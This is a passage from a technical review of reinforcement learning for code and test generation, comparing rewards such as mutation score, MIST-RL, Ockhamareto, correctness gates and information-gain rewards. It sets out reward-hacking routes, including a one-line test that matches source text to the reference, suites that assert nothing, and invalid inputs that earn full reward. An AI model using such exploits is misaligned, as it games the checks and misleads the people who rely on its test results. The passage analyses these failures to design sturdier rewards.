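Among the comparisons with repeated runs, only the one that reduced false negatives shows a clear gain. The main contrary result is the 2.4-point gain in RobustTests, which did not repeat its runs. In the SWE-Gym experiment, final scores on the original tasks had a standard deviation of about 2 points between seeds. If the RobustTests runs varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so chance could easily produce a 2.4-point gap. The benefit may still be real, but we would need repeated runs to know.

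Task difficulty probably matters too. MBPP problems are short, and a program that handles a few ordinary inputs is often correct. Contest problems have many slow or subtly wrong solutions that pass small tests, so a weak suite may reward methods that do not work. Stricter tests could therefore help more than they did on MBPP, but no one has repeated the MBPP experiment, with its five seeds and matched tasks, on contest problems.

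The length of training can also change the result of a comparison. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the researchers tracked progress on 100 separate problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models trained on original and audited tasks had similar scores for the first 40 steps, so an experiment that stopped there would have found little difference. By step 80, the original-task models had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while the audited-task models were at 53.0%. Zhang's 800-step runs showed no late change in false positives, but they reused the same 250 easy tasks.

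Comparisons of weaker and stronger test suites that use small models and short training runs may not hold for larger models or longer runs. A larger model writes fewer wrong programs, so there are fewer for a weak suite to reward. But it may also be better at finding wrong programs that pass, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 was in Rajan's audit, and a long training run gives it many more chances to do so.

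## What happens when test generators are trained on these metrics

A test generator can be trained by reinforcement learning, like a model that writes programs, with a metric scoring its suites. Even without such training, coverage and mutation score are only weak guides to which of a model's suites detect real bugs. Training can make them even weaker guides because it reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not the tests improve.

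### The cheapest way to raise each metric

Each of these suites for `is_leap` gets a perfect score on one metric but would be a poor grader:

| Reward | Cheap suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | calls the function for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 and asserts nothing | all | only those that crash |
| Share of tests that pass on the reference solution | asserts twenty times that 2024 gives True | all | only those wrong about 2024 |
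| Share of wrong programs rejected | contains one test that always fails | none | all |
| Mutation score | compares the program's source text with the reference solution | exact copies only | all |

In Python, the source comparison takes one assertion:

```
import inspect

def test_source():
    assert inspect.getsource(is_leap) == REFERENCE_TEXT
```

`REFERENCE_TEXT` is the text of the one-line `is_leap`. If the mutation tool edits the source file, every mutant has a different text, so this test kills all seven, including the equivalent mutant, `400` → `16`. It therefore outscores every valid suite, which can reach at most 6/7. It also rejects the correct six-statement version of `is_leap`, but this doesn't lower its score, because mutation scoring doesn't check whether a test accepts correct programs other than the reference solution.

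A reviewer would notice this test at once. Milder over-specified tests, such as one that checks which helper functions the program calls, are harder to spot and can also kill extra mutants.

The format of the tests limits what a generator can exploit. Contest tests consist of an input and an expected output, so they can't inspect source code. But a generator could still write inputs that break the task's rules. If the reference solution happens to handle such an input and other programs crash, the test seems to have caught a fault.

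### Expected exploits and observed ones

Many published precautions guard against exploits that designers expected. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) leaves coverage out of its reward because a test could raise coverage while asserting only that a result is not None. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards specific assertions but caps this part of the reward so that a model cannot gain by piling up assertions.

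*GRPO with State Mutations* (Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues, 2026) describes a training problem in a model that plans tests for computer-chip designs. When the training loss was averaged over tokens in one common way, the model wrote short, mostly uninformative plans and an occasional good one, which was enough to keep the average reward up. Changing the loss reduced the problem. The model was exploiting the training algorithm rather than a test metric.

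*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls another expected failure "permissiveness collapse". If a test earns more reward when more programs pass it, a test that every program passes earns the most. Such tests are easy to write, so the model should drift towards them.

The argument is plausible, but their experiment does not show the collapse. They trained one model to write both programs and tests, and compared several rewards for the tests. The model's programs solved 33.9% of problems with a pass-rate reward, 35.9% with the researchers' own reward, and 33.5% with no training on tests. These figures measure the programs, which were never graded with the generated tests during training. A collapse could explain the result, but the model may have learned less from writing tests for some other reason.

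Nunez and Najafirad define the pass-rate reward in two ways. In the main text, a test earns 1 if every correct program passes it, so a strict, correct test earns as much as a trivial one. In the appendix, the reward is the share of all programs that pass, so a strict test earns less. Training would favour trivial tests much more strongly under the appendix's definition.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, rewarding one version for any test that agreed with the reference solution and later requiring the other version's tests to catch wrong programs as well. The two versions wrote programs of about the same quality. Each then wrote 16 programs per problem, and the researchers used tests to choose one. Adding the model's own tests to a public test raised the share of problems solved by 0.87 percentage points for the version trained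 only on agreement and by 3.14 points for the other. This suggests that rewarding agreement alone produced tests that were often right but not very useful, though it does not show that the tests became more trivial during training.

### MIST-RL: a reward for each new kill

Rewarding the total mutation score does little to discourage redundant tests. Zhu and colleagues had an existing test generator write 20 tests per problem, and the first five or so accounted for over 85% of the final mutation score. MIST-RL therefore writes one test at a time and rewards it only for mutants that all the earlier tests missed. The reward for test number t is:

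- a fixed penalty if the test fails on the original function, in which case the suite ends there;
- −(base penalty × e^(γ × t / maximum number of tests)) if the test passes but kills no new mutant, where γ controls how fast the penalty grows;
- α × assertion quality + β × total weight of the newly killed mutants otherwise.

Mutants in more complex code have higher weights. The suite's reward is the sum over its tests divided by the square root of the number of tests, which reduces the advantage of long suites.

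Suppose all mutants of `is_leap` have equal weight and the model tests 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000 in that order. The tests kill 3, 1, 1 and 1 new mutants. A further test for 2028 would kill only the three mutants that the 2024 test already killed, so it would receive a penalty.

This rule can also penalise a useful test. If the model starts with 1900, 2000 and 2024, those three tests kill all six non-equivalent mutants, and a test for 2023 then earns a penalty. But without 2023, the suite accepts this wrong program, which leaves out the rule about 4:

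```
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0
```

The faulty leap-year function returns the correct result for 1900, 2000 and 2024 but returns True for 2023. The mutant pool does not contain this mistake, so the reward does not encourage the generator to test for it. Adding a mutant that replaces `y % 4 == 0` with `True` would fix this case.

MIST-RL uses simple rules to avoid equivalent mutants, such as checking that a changed constant differs from the original. The mutant that changes `400` to `16` would pass that check, so the reward can still encourage an over-specified test that kills it.

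Training nevertheless improved the tests considerably by these measures. On HumanEval+, the share of mutants killed rose from 29.2% for the untrained Llama-3-8B to 74.0%, and the share of tests that passed on the original function rose from 41.0% to 74.9%. Zhu and colleagues also used the tests to choose among ten candidate programs per problem. The chosen program was correct on five more of the benchmark's 164 problems than with the best earlier test generator, a gain of 3.05 percentage points. This small gain is some evidence that the tests improved at more than killing mutants.

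### Ockhamareto: a bonus for small suites

Ockhamareto writes the whole suite at once. Its basic reward is a quality score:

quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference + 0.8 × mutation score

A suite that does not run scores zero. Tests that fail on the reference evidently don't count as killing mutants, so a test that always fails doesn't raise the score. The untrained model's tests failed on the reference 72% of the time, and if those failures had counted, its mutation score would have been far above the reported 14.5%.

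However, a wrong test lowers the quality score only slightly. In a suite of three tests, one that fails on the reference lowers quality by 0.2 / 3, or 0.067. An increase of 8.3 percentage points in the mutation score offsets this. For example, three correct tests with a mutation score of 50% have a quality of 0.60, while two correct tests and a wrong one with a mutation score of 60% have a quality of 0.61. The second suite scores higher, even though it would reject the reference solution if used as a grader.

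Ockhamareto also rewards small suites. For each function, the model writes eight suites. One suite dominates another if it has higher quality with no more tests, or the same quality with fewer tests. Each undominated suite gets a bonus of 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for having fewer tests than the other undominated suites.

Huang and colleagues' formula can give a bonus to a suite that sacrifices quality to be smaller, because a larger suite can never dominate a smaller one. They write that such a suite earns no bonus. If the two undominated suites have three tests with a quality of 0.60 and five tests with a quality of 0.70, the smaller suite gets the full bonus of 0.30, for a total of 0.90. The larger gets 0.15, for a total of 0.85, so training favours the smaller suite despite its lower quality.

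The last part of the method, called segment credit, divides credit among the tests in a suite. Each test gets credit for the mutants that it is the first to kill. Huang and colleagues give this example of three tests that all pass on the reference, with 100 mutants:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants it is the first to kill | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of all mutants | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
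| Share minus the mean of 0.14 | +0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Credit, after multiplying by 0.5 | +0.13 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Ockhamareto adds each test's credit to the advantage of the tokens in that test, so training reinforces test 1 more than the other two.

Test 2 gets almost as much negative credit as test 3, even though it catches two faults that test 1 misses. The same happens with `is_leap`. If the suite tests 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000 in that order, the test for 2024 gets +0.107 credit and each of the others gets −0.036, yet only the tests for 1900 and 2000 reject B1 and B2. Their kills still raise the suite's total score, which partly offsets the negative credit, but segment credit gives more credit to tests that catch many easy faults than to tests that catch a few rare ones.

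### Transfer to real wrong submissions

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 Python functions with mutants. They then tested it on other functions from ULT and on contest problems from CodeContests, where wrong programs submitted by people replaced the mutants.

| Training | ULT: correct tests | ULT: mutation score | CodeContests: correct tests | CodeContests: wrong programs rejected |
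|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| GRPO with the quality score only | 42.0% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| MIST-RL | 72.7% | 31.3% | 64.1% | 32.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 68.8% | 49.9% | 61.5% | 44.6% |

Plain GRPO raised both parts of its reward on ULT. On CodeContests, more of its tests were correct, but they caught slightly fewer wrong programs. Results were similar on TestGenEval-Lite, a set of tasks from large software projects, where the share of correct tests rose from 46.7% to 76.7% and the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. These falls are small and may be due to chance, since each result seems to come from one training run. Still, the results show that a model can write many more correct tests without catching more faults.

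Ockhamareto's improvement carried over to real wrong programs, where the detection rate rose from 11.6% to 44.6%. Much of this gain probably came from writing correct expected outputs more often, because a test that fails on the reference gets no credit for detection. The tests also seem to have become better at distinguishing wrong programs from correct ones, since Ockhamareto had slightly fewer correct tests than MIST-RL but rejected 12 percentage points more of the wrong programs.

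This comparison counts only the first five tests in each suite. The untrained model and the two other trained models averaged 12 to 16 tests on ULT, so most of their tests did not count, whereas Ockhamareto averaged about three. The limit makes sense if people have to read and maintain the tests. But a grader for short programs can easily run 15 tests, and without the limit Ockhamareto's lead might be smaller.

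Small suites may also be inadequate for some functions. For 100 functions from ULT, Huang and colleagues estimated how many tests can be written before further tests start to add little. The estimates ranged from one to 14, with a median of three, and neither the length nor the complexity of the function predicted them. Ockhamareto never wrote more than six tests for any function in ULT.

Many of its tests are still wrong. On ULT, 31% failed on the reference solution, although this probably includes the roughly 15% of suites that didn't run and so scored zero. Deleting the failing tests wouldn't lower the mutation score, but identifying them requires a reference solution.

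Putting more weight on segment credit also lowered the share of correct tests, even though the scheme penalizes failing tests. Without segment credit, 77.1% of the tests were correct and the mutation score was 41.2%. With the default weight, the figures were 68.8% and 49.9%. With a higher weight, they fell to 62.5% and 43.1%, partly because more suites failed to run.

Larger models show a similar trade-off. Before training, 54.6% of the 27-billion-parameter model's tests were correct, twice the smallest model's share. Training doubled its mutation score, from 30.5% to 61.0%, but raised its share of correct tests only to 60.1%, less than the small model reached after training. We would expect roughly this result from a reward that gives correctness a weight of only 0.2.

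### Correctness gates and two-stage training

A correctness gate gives tests credit for catching faults only if they accept the reference solution. Kochar and colleagues use one for chip designs. Their model writes a test plan, another model turns it into a runnable test, and the plan gets credit for detecting mutants only if the correct design passes. They describe the gate as a precaution against reward hacking.

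Training raised the share of tests that accepted the correct design from 15.7% to 33.3%. The share that accepted it and also detected a mutant rose from 6.7% to 13.9%. Among the tests that accepted the correct design, 43% detected a mutant before training and 42% did after. The improvement therefore seems to come entirely from writing more correct tests, not stricter ones. The gate blocks tests that reject everything, but a test that compares source text would still pass.

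A strict gate can also leave a weak model with too little reward to learn from. On ULT, 27.6% of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B's tests were correct. If errors were independent, only 2% of three-test suites would be fully correct, and 84% of groups of eight suites would contain none.

Xu and colleagues deal with this problem by training in two stages. The model writes one test at a time, consisting of an input and an expected output. In stage 1, a test receives a reward of 1 if the reference solution gives the expected output and the test is not copied from an example in the task. Stage 2 begins when about 75% of the tests meet this standard, which took 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter model. To receive the reward in stage 2, a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. When the researchers used the stage 2 reward from the start, the smaller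 model received almost no reward for many steps.

The wrong programs come from the model's own recent answers, so the pool changes as the model improves, which helps keep the tests relevant to its current mistakes. But the stage 2 reward does not check that inputs obey the task's rules, and it counts a crash or timeout by the wrong program as a success. An invalid input that works on the reference solution can therefore earn the full reward.

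After training, Xu and colleagues choose the candidate program that passes the most tests. They derive a bound on how often this goes wrong, assuming that the tests are independent, the inputs are valid and at least one candidate is correct:

probability of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−K × (δ − α)² / 2)

N is the number of candidates and K is the number of tests. α is the share of tests with a wrong expected output. For each wrong candidate, we calculate the share of all tests that are correct and that the candidate fails, and δ is the lowest of these shares. Stage 1 should lower α and stage 2 should raise δ. With 16 candidates and δ − α = 0.5, the bound is 0.5% for 64 tests. For 16 tests, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

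Wrong tests do much less harm when the goal is to choose the program that passes the most tests than when a program must pass them all. A generator whose tests rank programs well may therefore still be a poor source of all-or-nothing rewards.

### Information-gain rewards

Nunez and Najafirad reward a test for how much its results reveal about which programs are good. For each task, the model writes 16 programs, and trusted tests give each program a score, the share of these tests that it passes. The reward for a new test is the mutual information between its result (pass or fail) and these scores:

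information gain = sum of P(result, score) × ln[P(result, score) / (P(result) × P(score))]

The sum runs over every combination of result and score. The reward is set to zero unless better programs are more likely to pass. A test gets zero if every program passes it or every program fails it.

In one task from the study, eight of the 16 programs were correct. A test that accepted all eight correct programs and only one of the wrong ones earned 0.685. Another test also had the right expected output, but all 16 programs passed it, so it earned 0. A pass-rate reward would have given the second test at least as much as the first.

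This reward also discourages over-specified tests if the pool contains several correct programs that differ in the relevant detail. For example, a test that compares a program's source code with the reference text would earn no reward if none of the 16 programs matched that text. A reward based on mutants and a single reference solution does not discourage such tests.

But the reward favors tests that half the programs fail, which can earn up to ln 2, or 0.693. If only one of the 16 programs fails, the maximum is 0.234, even if that program contains a rare mistake that no other test catches. The estimate is also unreliable with so few programs. If all 16 have different scores, each score identifies one program, so any test that exactly half of them pass earns the full 0.693, provided that the programs that pass have an even slightly higher average score than those that fail. A test with random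 results would meet this condition about half the time.

Before calculating the rewards, Nunez and Najafirad also favour tests whose results differ across the 16 programs, which prevents many copies of one test from dominating training. This selection cannot add kinds of test that the model never writes. In one task, programs had to update and copy two lists. Instead of making a copy, a faulty program made both names refer to the same list, so changing one changed the other. The 16 selected tests differed in both inputs and results, but the faulty program passed them all because none made a copy, changed one list and then read the other.

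The researchers also checked the trained model's tests on new problems. Of the programs that passed all 16 tests, 86.8% were correct, so a grader that accepts only those programs would be fairly precise. But it would reject every program that passed 12 to 15 tests, and 53.7% of those were correct. The true positive rate also depends on the number of programs in each group, which the researchers do not report.

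### Held-out programs

Scoring a generator's suites on wrong programs from another source should reveal whether it has learned to kill only the mutants in its training pool. The CodeContests results are a fairly strong check of this kind, because Ockhamareto trained on mutants of library functions, while the contest submissions were written by people.

However, held-out wrong programs cannot reveal over-specified tests. The source comparison, for example, would detect all of them. Revealing over-specified tests requires held-out correct programs, such as those Luo and colleagues include in TC-Bench. Ockhamareto's evaluation reports how many tests pass on the reference but not how many other correct programs its suites accept.

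The most direct safeguard would be to compute the reward using several different correct programs, but a new training task may have only one trusted solution.

### Predicting the scores without running the tests

Running every suite on every mutant is slow, so some researchers train a model to predict the result. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and predicts whether the tests will run successfully, whether the new test will increase coverage and whether it will kill more mutants. One version took less than three hours to process a dataset that had taken several days to build and run.

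The predictions are only moderately accurate. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.69 on the validation set. On newer projects, with tests written by other models, the best model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 depending on the language and the prediction.

Its estimates of how many tests are useful, meaning that they run correctly and raise coverage or mutation score, can be far off. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it predicted that 27% of the tests were useful, but only 8% were. The overall estimate for GPT-5 was close, at 33% compared with an actual 36%, but the estimate was much too low for Go programs (41% instead of 67%) and much too high for Java (27% instead of 7%).

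Bruches and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a reward in reinforcement learning but have not tried it. The test writer would learn to score well on the predictor, which imperfectly predicts mutation score, itself an imperfect guide to real bugs. The predictor is also worst at recognising faulty tests written by a language model and often overlooks problems such as missing dependencies, so the test writer could learn to produce such tests.

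Using the predictor only to decide which tests to run would be safer. The final reward would still come from running them, so a wrong prediction could waste computation or discard a good test, but it could not earn a bad test any reward.
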